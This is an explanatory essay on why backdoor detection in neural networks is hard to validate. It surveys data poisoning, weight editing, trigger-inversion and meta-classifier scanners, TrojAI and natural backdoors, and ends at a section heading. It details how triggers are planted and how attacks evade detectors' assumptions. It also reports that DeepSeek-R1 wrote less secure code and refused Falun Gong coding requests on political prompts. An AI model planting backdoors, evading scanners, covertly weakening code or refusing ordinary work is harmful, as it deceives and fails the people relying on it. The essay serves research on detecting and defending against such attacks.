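# Why backdoor detection in neural networks is hard to validate

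## How backdoors are planted and how detectors are tested

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, an odd phrase in a film review or a date in a prompt. Many authors write "trojan" instead of "backdoor". A neural network computes its answers from its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts using examples, so nobody can find a backdoor by reading the weights the way a programmer might spot a suspicious line in source code. Trying the model out doesn't help much either, because it answers normally when the trigger is absent.

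Backdoors matter because many people use networks that somebody else trained. They pay a provider to train one, or they download a trained model and adapt it to their own task with further training (fine-tuning). Researchers have built detectors that classify a model as backdoored or clean, and they usually test them on models they have backdoored themselves. It is much harder to establish how well a detector would work on a stranger's model than to show that it works on these.

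### Planting a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worked out the basic method of planting a backdoor, using a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added a single bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label of their choosing, and trained the network on originals and copies together. They had checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so the pixel could not appear by accident. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The backdoored networks erred on ordinary digits at most 0.17 percentage points more often than a clean network, and they missed the attacker's label on digits with the pixel at most 0.09% of the time. In this method, called data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples and leaves the training procedure unchanged.

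The same team then used photographs of American road signs. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

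Why would a customer accept such a network? In the scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, the customer sends a network design to an outside trainer, gets weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on some held-out images clears a bar. None of those images has a sticker on it. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the honest network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones, so the check passes. (The averages do hide something. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, but a customer with no honest network for comparison would have no reason to find that odd.)

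Text classifiers can be backdoored in much the same way. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, attacked an LSTM (an older type of network for sequences such as sentences) that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" at random places in some negative reviews from the training set and relabelled those reviews as positive. After training, the network usually classified negative reviews containing that sentence as positive.

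The standard vocabulary fits this example easily. The inserted sentence is the trigger. The target, or target class, is the output that the attacker wants, here "positive". The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered: 100 doctored reviews against a training set of 10,000 make 1%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. It was 84.5% for the honest network and stayed between 83.5% and 84.4% for the backdoored ones. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of trigger-carrying inputs on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. For a classifier:

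ASR = (triggered inputs from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class) ÷ (all triggered inputs from non-target classes)

The ratio counts only inputs from non-target classes because, when the target class is positive, a review that was already positive would count as a success even without a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) calls this ratio the "label flip rate". It can be above zero even for a clean model, which still mislabels some inputs. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), a clean sentiment classifier scored 4.2%. The choice of inputs and baseline can change the result considerably.

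Dai and Chen measured attack success rate (ASR) on 300 triggered reviews per trigger sentence and averaged over five runs. With a five-word trigger, 50 poisoned reviews gave an ASR of 57.5%, 100 gave 82.0% and 200 gave 96.8%. With a fifteen-word trigger, 100 poisoned reviews gave 95.5%. An experimenter can therefore make a backdoor stronger or weaker by changing the trigger length or the number of poisoned reviews, with little effect on clean accuracy.

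Poisoning rates are a poor way to compare how much work an attacker has to do on datasets of different sizes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) and found that an attack needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents across these sizes. If that number is constant, the rate an attack needs falls as the dataset grows. Poisoning 1% of a dataset of 10,000 reviews takes only 100 poisoned reviews, but poisoning 1% of a web-scale corpus would take an unrealistic amount of work.

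An attacker who can change a model's weights can also plant a backdoor without using the training data, which leaves no poisoned training set behind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's multi-year TrojAI research programme, describes one such attack, BadEdit. It directly rewrites a small part of a language model's weights, using 15 clean text samples and their poisoned counterparts, and often reaches success rates near 100%.

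### Four tasks that go by the name of defence

That last fact is one reason to be clear about what a "backdoor defence" does. Researchers use the phrase for at least four tasks, which require different materials and address different questions.

One detection task is to find the poisoned examples in a training set. In *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), the defender has the training texts and tries to locate the words of the trigger sentence in them. Someone who downloaded only the finished model can't use this approach.

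Another approach is to flag triggered inputs while the model is in use. STRIP overlays an incoming image with other images and measures how much the prediction varies. A trigger tends to override everything else in the image, so a prediction that barely changes is suspicious. This method checks one input at a time and can't reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

Scanning means checking a finished model for a backdoor before anyone deploys it. The scanner has the model and perhaps a small set of clean examples, but no triggered inputs and usually no training data.

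Repair, also called purification or mitigation, means changing the model so that the trigger no longer works, for instance by removing neurons that respond to it or by retraining. It can be done without first determining whether a backdoor exists. Reese and colleagues point out that repair reduces accuracy on clean inputs somewhat, so if the model had no backdoor, the owner loses accuracy for no benefit.

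Comparisons across these tasks can easily mislead. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared their scanner with STRIP and with a method for finding poisoned data. Neither method classifies whole models, so they averaged each method's scores over the training set and used the average as a score for the model. Several of the results were no better than chance, but Xu and colleagues say it would be unfair to conclude that the other methods don't work.

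Scanning is the main subject here, but repair matters too because people cite its results as evidence in the same way. Researchers plant a backdoor, apply the repair, and report how far the attack success rate fell. TrojAI scored its repair competitions on that drop and on how much of its ordinary performance the model kept.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion, one of the two main kinds of scanner, starts from a suspected output and searches for an input pattern that produces it. The standard example is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019).

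Neural Cleanse measures, for each class, the smallest alteration that makes a network assign every input to that class, and looks for a class where it is unusually small. Making a clean network classify every picture of a digit as a 4 takes a large alteration, because the same change has to work on 1s, 7s and 0s. If an attacker has trained the network to classify any picture with a white square in the corner as a 4, adding the square is enough. The smallest alteration for the target class therefore can't be larger than the trigger, while the other classes still require a large one.

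The search needs a way to describe an alteration. Wang and colleagues use a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the original pixel completely, and where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was. For a candidate target class y, the scanner then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

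ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's output on the altered image and ℓ measures how far that output is from "class y". The second term, |m|, is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels painted over. The weight λ sets the trade-off between a pattern that works and a pattern that is small, and the procedure keeps adjusting it so that the pattern still converts more than 99% of the images. Because every part of this expression is differentiable, ordinary gradient descent (repeated small steps downhill) can do the search.

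The scanner repeats this for every class, treating each in turn as the attacker's target, and produces one candidate pattern per class. For a face recogniser with 1,283 people, this takes about 14.6 seconds per pattern on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in all.

What remains is to decide whether any pattern is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse takes the median of the pattern sizes, then each size's distance from that median, and then the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is

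|size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

where the constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations for a normal distribution. A class whose pattern lies on the small side with an index above 2 counts as infected, and a model with an infected class counts as backdoored. Take an invented case in which ten classes need patterns of 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80 and 85 pixels. The median is 71 and the MAD is 7. The class at 12 pixels gets an index of about 5.7 and the scanner flags it. The class at 60 gets about 1.1 and passes.

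Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They planted four of the backdoors themselves with the BadNets method, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two models came from the inventors of a different attack. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean models stayed below 2. Identifying the target class was somewhat less reliable. In the 1,283-person face recogniser, the rule flagged the true target and 23 other classes. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 other classes would be expected to fall that low by chance, so 23 is not surprising. But the rule flagged none in the clean version of the same network, which suggests that the normal distribution is a rough guide at best and that the threshold of 2 is more a convention than a calibrated error rate.

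The method also assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on inputs from all or most classes, and that most classes have no backdoor. The last assumption is needed because the method finds the target class by looking for one that differs from the rest. BadNets had already included an attack that doesn't meet these assumptions, in which the trigger turns each digit into the next one up, and later attacks evaded Neural Cleanse by violating at least one of them.

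The search has to be adapted for language models because words are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the scanner searches among the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model (embeddings) for a string that pushes clean texts into a suspected target class when attached to them. The scanner then bases its verdict on how low the error got and on the attack success rate of the string it found, which may or may not be the attacker's trigger. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew, but also computationally demanding.

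### Weight analysis and meta-classifiers

The other kind of scanner learns from examples what backdoored models look like, without needing to find a trigger. It is built around a meta-classifier, a classifier that takes whole models as inputs rather than images or sentences.

To train this kind of detector, a developer starts with a set of models, some clean and some deliberately backdoored, each labelled correctly. The developer then reduces each model to a list of numbers. In weight analysis proper, these are calculated directly from the weights. They might be simple statistics for each layer, or eigenvalues, which summarise the structure of a layer's weight matrix. The developer then uses a standard learning method, such as a random forest, to find differences between the two groups. This approach is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model on any input. According to Reese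 and colleagues, it works best on smaller models for which a reference set exists, and it works less well on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor are hard to distinguish from everything else the weights encode.

Xu and colleagues' detector uses a model's behaviour instead of its weights. To train it, they built 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored "shadow models" for each task, using only 2% of the original training data. For each backdoored model, they randomly chose the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the target class, and a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%. The shadow models were often inaccurate, with 39% accuracy on a standard set of small colour photographs compared with 61% for the models to be scanned, but they only had to show the difference between clean and backdoored models.

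Each shadow model then receives the same ten queries. For a task with ten classes, its combined outputs form a list of 100 numbers, which a small two-layer network turns into a score for how likely the model is to contain a backdoor. The queries start as random noise, and training adjusts them along with the scoring network so that clean and backdoored models tend to produce different outputs. To scan an unknown model, the user runs the ten trained queries through it and feeds the outputs to the scoring network, without needing access to the model's weights.

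The average AUC was above 97% on test models with the two kinds of attack that the random draws had covered. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The lowest AUC was 89.2%, on film reviews.

Training the meta-classifier on models with planted backdoors makes a large difference. Xu and colleagues also built a version trained only on clean models, which flagged anything unusual. It scored 99.98% on one attack against electricity-consumption data, 61.6% on digits with a small trigger, and no better than chance on digits with a faint trigger spread over the whole image. They left explaining this variation to future work. At least on these tasks, then, reliable detection depended on examples of backdoors, which came from a distribution the developers specified. Xu and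 colleagues acknowledge that this distribution does not cover every kind of backdoor. They separately tested some attacks outside it and suggest adding new kinds to the training population as they turn up.

### The usual experiment

In the standard test of a scanner, researchers choose a task and a type of network, then plant backdoors in a batch of models using a published attack. They check that clean accuracy has not dropped much and that the attack success rate is high. They then train a matching batch of clean models and run the scanner on both batches. They report how many backdoored models the scanner caught and, in the better papers, how many clean ones it flagged by mistake.

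Checking that an attack succeeds is sensible, since there is little reason to detect a backdoor that doesn't work, but it means that detectors are tested on backdoors tuned to be strong. Wang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned images between 10% and 20% to get success rates above 95%. In the tests of Xu and colleagues, the backdoored models had average success rates of 90% to 99.8%, depending on the task and attack.

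Larger benchmarks follow the same pattern with more variety. TrojAI built 19,264 models over its lifetime, about half of them backdoored, for tasks ranging from image recognition to malware detection and language modelling. Yan and colleagues describe one language round with 420 models, nine combinations of task and network design, 197 trigger phrases, and poisoning rates between 1% and 10%. These settings are far more varied than a white square in a corner, but somebody still chose them in advance. Yan and colleagues argue that such defaults favour backdoors that work well and train quickly, whereas a real attacker would care more about escaping detection.

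In all of these experiments, the experimenter knows the trigger and uses it to make the model, measure the attack success rate, and mark the scanner's verdict right or wrong. In TrojAI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept this knowledge from the detectors' developers by running their submissions, without a network connection, on models the developers had never seen. But NIST still had a record of which models contained a backdoor and what triggered it. A person who downloads a model from a public repository has the weights and perhaps a few hundred clean examples. They can measure clean accuracy but not the attack success rate, because they have no trigger to insert. If the scanner passes the model, they have no record to check the verdict against.

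## What counts as ground truth for a backdoor

Researchers call a record like NIST's the ground truth, meaning the correct answers they score a detector against. NIST's record lists what its staff did to each model. People who ask whether a model has a backdoor usually want to know other things too, such as whether a hidden trigger would work on it or whether somebody means them harm. These questions can have different answers for the same model.

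### Four meanings of "this model has a backdoor"

Someone who says this may mean any of the following:

- Somebody tampered with the model, for instance by poisoning its training data or editing its weights. This is a claim about the model's history.
- A trigger exists that reliably changes the model's behaviour. This is a claim about the network as it now stands, whatever its history.
- A particular trigger is the one that somebody inserted.
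- Somebody intended harm.

When a real criminal carries out a successful attack, they have tampered with the training data, the trigger works, it is the trigger they inserted, and they intended harm. People seldom separate these four conditions, probably because such an attack meets all of them. In the road-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, somebody tampered with the training data and the yellow square they inserted works as a trigger, but nobody intended harm.

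Tampering with training data does not guarantee a working trigger. With 50 poisoned reviews, Dai and Chen's trigger sentence flipped the model's classification of only 57.5% of negative reviews. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes an even weaker backdoor, planted with a clean-label attack that added a trigger to 1.5% of a training set of small photographs without changing their labels. The network correctly classified 86.9% of ordinary images and 75.6% of images carrying the trigger.

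A model can also have a working trigger that nobody put there. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded VGG16, a standard image classifier, from the official website of the PyTorch software library. They found a small patch that makes it assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to a single wrong class.

Even when someone has inserted a trigger, other patterns can have the same effect. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI traffic-sign classifier whose planted trigger was a photo filter. The programme's testers searched for small patches that would fool the classifier and found one that caused the same misclassification as the filter when placed on the sign. A scanner that found this patch would have found a working trigger, but not the planted one.

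A model can contain a backdoor even if the people who built and released it intended no harm. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), which Khaddaj and colleagues cite, Adi, Baum and colleagues use backdoors as watermarks so that owners can show that a copied model is theirs. A company may also train a model in good faith on web text that includes documents a stranger maliciously poisoned.

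Benchmarks nearly always define ground truth by whether someone tampered with the model. In TrojAI, the correct answer was "backdoored" if the test team had poisoned the model. This causes few errors for poisoned models, because researchers usually check that the planted trigger works. They label a model "clean" because nobody poisoned it, and they rarely check that no trigger works on it. Confirming that would require ruling out every possible alteration of the input.

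Reese and colleagues themselves define a trojan in a way that doesn't match this scoring. Their methods chapter defines it as a backdoor that makes a network "behave in a specific way when presented with a specific trigger". This definition describes the network as it is, without requiring tampering or intent. The summary at the front requires both, describing trojans as "malicious, hidden backdoors intentionally embedded within an AI model".

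If a network keeps misclassifying one kind of input, it can be hard to tell whether it has a trojan or is just badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters after training to make an untouched network err, cause similar trouble because a patch found this way behaves much like a trigger. The test team tried to make trojans easier to distinguish by training its models to resist adversarial examples and requiring a minimum accuracy. The confusion persisted, and the competing teams had to write filters to remove false alarms that came from ordinary misclassification.

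### Working triggers in models that nobody poisoned

Tao and colleagues set out to show that weaknesses like the VGG16 patch, which they call natural backdoors (another name for natural trojans), are common. They collected 56 models from public sources, including 20 image classifiers from the PyTorch site, 20 more from two popular GitHub repositories, and 14 text models. They looked for triggers that already worked on these models and had the same forms as those in 20 published backdoor attacks.

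Their definition has four conditions. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs. The trigger must move altered inputs into a chosen target class. One fixed transformation must do this for most inputs of the victim class, so a separately designed alteration for each image doesn't count. And a person looking at the altered input must still see the original class. In symbols, a model f is exploitable by a transformation g if

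E[ℓ(f(g(x)), y_t)] ≤ τ

where x ranges over inputs from the victim class, y_t is the target class, ℓ measures how far the output is from that class, and τ is a small threshold. Since nobody has a formula for human perception, Tao and colleagues replace the condition about it with a limit on distance:

Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

Here h turns an input into a description, such as its pixels, visual style or frequencies; Φ measures the distance between two descriptions; and β is another small threshold. By design, the definition does not depend on how the backdoor arose. Tao and colleagues compare backdoors to flaws in ordinary software, which are dangerous whether or not a programmer put them there on purpose.

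The search is a broader form of trigger inversion. For local alterations, it fits a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but allows both to vary with the image. For alterations that spread over the whole image, such as filters, it converts the image into a compact numerical description, adjusts that description with a small trainable layer, and converts the result back into an image.

They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. The VGG16 patch covers 0.9% of the image, compared with 4.6% for the planted trigger shown next to it. On one text classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the label of 90% of the film reviews they tested. They also searched for a small change to an image's frequencies, a kind of trigger that none of the 20 attacks used. Its attack success rate averaged 89.4% across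 20 models.

The count of 315 natural backdoors depends on the thresholds and on the forms of alteration that the search covers, and with loose enough limits almost any network would count as having one. The individual cases are better evidence, especially those in which the natural trigger is smaller than a typical planted one and nearly as reliable. Tao and colleagues call these backdoors natural because they assume that nobody poisoned the models they downloaded. That is very reasonable for models from PyTorch's own website, but it requires trusting the publisher, which a scanner is supposed to make unnecessary.

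If a scanner flags VGG16 because of the patch, the result is a false alarm under TrojAI's rules, but Tao and colleagues would call it a correct detection. The two groups can agree on everything the network does and still label the result differently.

### How TrojAI looked for natural trojans

TrojAI's testers, who have studied the question themselves, prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because they think "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model.

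They first listed the clean models that at least half the teams' best submissions had misclassified in each of twelve competition rounds. This gave 126 models out of 1,730 overall, or about 7%, with rates between 1% and 14% in individual rounds. They then compared these models' settings with those of random draws from all the clean models in the same round. The misclassified models tended to have had stronger training against adversarial examples, which the test team had used to keep natural weaknesses distinct from planted ones. In one round, half of them came from just one of eleven datasets, a set of grocery reviews. These are correlations, and they did not appear in every round. The study also did not establish that any of the 126 models had a working trigger, since the detectors may have performed poorly on unusual models.

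The testers next searched directly for working triggers in the traffic-sign models of Round 11. They optimised patches to cause consistent misclassification in both clean and poisoned models. They tried three patch sizes, placed the patches either on the sign or in a corner of the background, and ran each search from five random starts. Large background patches worked on nearly every model, but a patch that big in effect becomes the main sign in the picture. The small patches on the sign, covering 5% to 15% of it, were the most relevant because they matched the form of the planted triggers.

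With these small patches, only the poisoned models had a tail of very high success rates. Many of the patches in that tail reproduced the planted backdoor. Of those whose original class had a planted trigger, 73% sent images to the same wrong label as that trigger. Once the testers removed every patch that shared an original or target class with a planted trigger, the success rates on clean and poisoned models looked much the same. Black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs always did worse than the optimised patterns, so the patches were not succeeding merely by covering part of the sign.

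Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist, that they are weaker than planted triggers, which TrojAI engineered to work almost 100% of the time, and that they did not appear to interfere with the programme's scores. (They also mention 80% as a ceiling on success rates, but the sentence as printed conflicts with their own account of the recovered triggers, perhaps because a "not" is missing. The comparison of clean and poisoned models is safer evidence.)

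That conclusion is reasonable for Round 11, but there are good reasons not to extend it much further. Only one of the 108 clean models in that round had misled half the teams, compared with 36 of 252 in Round 5, so there were hardly any errors for natural patches to account for. The testers also tried only patches that resembled planted triggers, whereas Tao and colleagues searched for many other forms. Strength is also a poor way to define the difference between natural and planted triggers, since TrojAI's planted triggers were strong because the test team made them strong. An attacker satisfied with a 50% success rate could plant a trigger about as strong as a natural one.

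The testers also proposed a score for weaknesses that don't involve a patch. Their example is a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base, and the classifier might then label the base a school. To look for such weaknesses, they take all the test images of one class, divide them by some attribute such as cloud cover, and compare the model's error rates p and p′ in the two groups:

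S = (p − p′) ÷ √[p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

where n and n′ are the numbers of images in the groups and p\* is the error rate in both together. This is the usual statistic for comparing two proportions. They applied it to a network that they had fine-tuned on a collection of over a million satellite images, with about 60 categories and an accuracy of 67%. For military facilities, photographs taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rest with a score of −14.3.

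Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a score that extreme, even though the testers tried many time windows and kept the most extreme one. But the score grows with the number of images, so it doesn't measure how large the difference is. The method also assumes that attributes such as hour and location are independent, which is doubtful for satellite photographs. The testers did not test whether detectors raise more false alarms on models with high scores, and left that to future work.

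TrojAI produced less evidence about language models. Under the heading *Natural Trojans For Large Language Models*, Reese and colleagues define natural trojans as unintended harmful behaviours caused by patterns or biases in untampered training data, and they note that very few people have studied them. But the experiments under that heading use models that researchers had poisoned on purpose, and they give no estimate of how often language models acquire natural trojans. The testers measured attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others. In one experiment, they gave a poisoned Llama model one question, with and without the model's trigger. In the other, they gave one clean and two poisoned Gemma models five prompts for each of two trigger words, and each poisoned model gave more attention weight to its own trigger than the other two models did.

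### Why a trigger can be indistinguishable from an ordinary feature

It might seem that better measurement would eventually separate natural triggers from planted ones. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that measurement alone cannot do it. They are concerned with finding poisoned examples in a training set, and they claim that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from the features that belong there. Their argument runs roughly like this:

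1. A trigger is a feature of the data. They define a feature as any function that gives 1 for some inputs and 0 for the others. "Contains a yellow square" is such a function, and so is "contains cat ears".
2. Ordinary datasets already contain features that work as triggers. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". Liu, Lee and colleagues had found in 2019 that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.
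3. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks like one of these features. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels as they were. Classifiers trained on the result leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared in other pictures. Yet each altered example is a picture of a cat with a hat, correctly labelled "cat".
4. To pick out the inserted examples, a detector has to know something about what the data would look like without them. In the classical statistics of contaminated data, this knowledge comes from an assumption, for instance that the honest data roughly follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs.
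5. Without some such assumption, then, the task is ill-defined.

A photographer might contribute 500 pictures of cats in hats to a dataset, or an attacker might make exactly the same 500 pictures and slip them in. The resulting files would be identical, so a detector that examines only the files couldn't distinguish the two cases. Yet if "backdoored" means that somebody tampered with the data, only the attacker's dataset is backdoored.

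The argument also applies to scanners when the attacker poisons the training data. Training computes a model from a dataset and some random numbers, so a scanner can't tell from models trained on the two sets of cat pictures which history was the real one. The argument applies less directly when the attacker edits the weights, because honest training might never produce such weights.

Khaddaj and colleagues support the claim with examples rather than a theorem, although other researchers have proved formal limits in particular settings. The hats in their examples also look somewhat pasted on, and the researchers suggest that more careful editing would help. More importantly, the claim is conditional, so it still allows for many detectors that work when their assumptions hold. For example, anybody who knows what stop signs normally look like can spot a yellow square on one.

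The argument does imply that every defence depends on some assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations, but attackers have found ways to prevent this. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, so it may miss a conspicuous but natural-looking trigger such as a hat. Other defences assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, but a clean-label attack can violate this assumption. Others assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. Rare features also matter in real datasets, so these defences can guarantee protection against only a small number of poisoned examples if the model is to stay accurate.

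### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, namely that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. To make "strongest" precise, they consider a model's average output on examples with some feature when exactly k of its training examples contain that feature. Call this g(k). The output is a margin: the model's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. The strength of the feature is then

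s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the gain from one more example. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed a good deal, while one more picture with grass in it hardly matters. The assumption is that when the training set contains a certain share of the poisoned examples, the backdoor's strength exceeds that of every other equally common feature by at least some fixed amount.

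Their expectation is sensible. The trigger doesn't work without any poisoned examples, so g(0) is low, but it works with all p of them, so g(p) is high. The curve therefore has to rise steeply somewhere in between.

To use the assumption, they trained 100,000 networks for each of eight test settings, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each training example affects the output on every other. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly support one another, and usually deleted the 10% of the training set that appeared most often in such groups. Networks trained on the remaining data were as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones, to within one percentage point. In one setting, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1%. The deletion lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. All eight settings used CIFAR-10, so none included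 the hat attack on ImageNet.

The assumption can fail because the method measures the curve's slope at only one point. The curve has to rise steeply somewhere, but the rise may be over by that point. This happened in one of the paper's own experiments, with 5% of the training images poisoned. A random half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference. The backdoor's measured strength was essentially zero, and strength separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUC of only 60.9%. Using 30% of the dataset instead of half raised the AUC to 99.3%. But calculating the AUC requires knowing which images are poisoned, so a defender could not have used it to detect the failure.

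The assumption also fails if an ordinary feature is stronger than the backdoor, which might happen when an attacker settles for a weak trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the ordinary feature would then make a more effective trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. This is a good answer for someone who wants to remove whatever gives an outsider the most control over the model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the data, because it considers only how strongly a feature affects the network and not how the feature got there.

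A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so the procedure would delete a tenth of it as well. The owner can use the procedure to clean data they already distrust, but not to find out whether the data contained a backdoor.

### A released model of unknown history

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. Outsiders can therefore run the model, but they don't have a full record of how DeepSeek trained it. That November, the American security firm CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

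The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied an irrelevant detail about the client, such as being a financial institution based in Tibet. They tried 121 versions of this detail and ran every combination five times, for 30,250 responses per model. Another language model graded the security of the code on a scale from 1 to 5. On 85 responses that a person had also graded, the grader model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

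DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when given no added detail, and in 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but by these figures it is about 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

On its own, the Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Five runs of 50 tasks make 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 for the baseline if that also comes from 250 responses. If the responses are independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time in a single comparison, and the study allowed for 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet had statistically significant effects. Results combined over many prompts would be stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike does not describe the test it used.

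In a separate and much larger effect, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined to answer. The researchers ran the raw weights, so a filter in DeepSeek's app cannot explain the refusals.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek-R1 has a backdoor, because nobody outside the company can say whether anyone tampered with it, and it isn't obvious what would count as tampering in this case. CrowdStrike points to Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and suggests that DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. If so, the developer was carrying out its own policy, and there may never have been an untampered version.

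Whether the model has a working trigger depends on the behaviour in question. Mentioning Tibet raises the rate of insecure code from 19% to 27%, which is too small a change to give anyone control over the output. CrowdStrike stresses that the model will not produce insecure code every time. An experimenter who had planted this trigger would probably discard the model as a failed attack. The refusals are a better candidate for a working trigger, but they look more like censorship than a secret mechanism for an attacker.

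It is also unclear whether anyone inserted a trigger, and if so which one. It could be a word, a whole subject, or a combination of place and client. CrowdStrike found the effect because its researchers had guessed that political subjects would matter, but they had no record of an inserted trigger to check their guesses against.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the results. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model specifically to write insecure code, and finds emergent misalignment more plausible, in which training aimed at one kind of behaviour also changes the model's behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike suggests that the model may have learned negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs" during political training, and that these associations then affected its code. If so, the insecure code would be a natural trojan, even though the training behind it was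 deliberate. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

A smaller Llama model further trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses showed the same biases, often in more extreme form. Anyone who trains a model this way may pass on a weakness they neither inserted nor know about.

If a scanner flagged DeepSeek-R1, nobody could judge whether the result was correct without first choosing a definition of a backdoor. Outsiders can test only whether a trigger works, which is one of the four definitions. For the other three, the developer holds the evidence, if it exists.

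### Why real attacks don't supply the missing answers

One remedy would be to test scanners on backdoors that real attackers put into released models, but none of the studies discussed so far does this. Researchers planted the backdoors in BadNets and TrojAI themselves, Tao and colleagues looked for weaknesses that nobody had planted, and CrowdStrike could not establish the origin of what it found. Reese and colleagues cite demonstrations that an attacker can poison data collected from the web. These are good evidence that the attack is feasible, but they don't provide confirmed malicious models on which to test a scanner.

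To confirm that a suspicious behaviour is a backdoor, an investigator would need a working trigger and evidence of how it got there, such as the poisoned training examples, the original weights for comparison, or a confession. They would also need evidence of malice. As Reese and colleagues note, organisations that use other people's models can often see little or none of the training data. A real backdoor could therefore remain an unexplained oddity indefinitely, so the number of confirmed cases is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

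Even a few dozen confirmed backdoors would not yield a trustworthy detection rate, because the ones people discover are probably easier to find than the rest. To calculate the share of real backdoors that a scanner catches, its developers would also have to count the ones nobody found. A false alarm rate is similarly hard to measure because it requires released models that are known to be clean. If "clean" means that no trigger works, none of the 56 models that Tao and colleagues downloaded would qualify.

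## What an attack success rate measures, and what it cannot show after a repair

Few real backdoors have been confirmed, so researchers rely on the attack success rate (ASR) of backdoors they planted themselves. The ASR can change considerably depending on which inputs and trigger they choose and what they count as success.

### Choices behind the number

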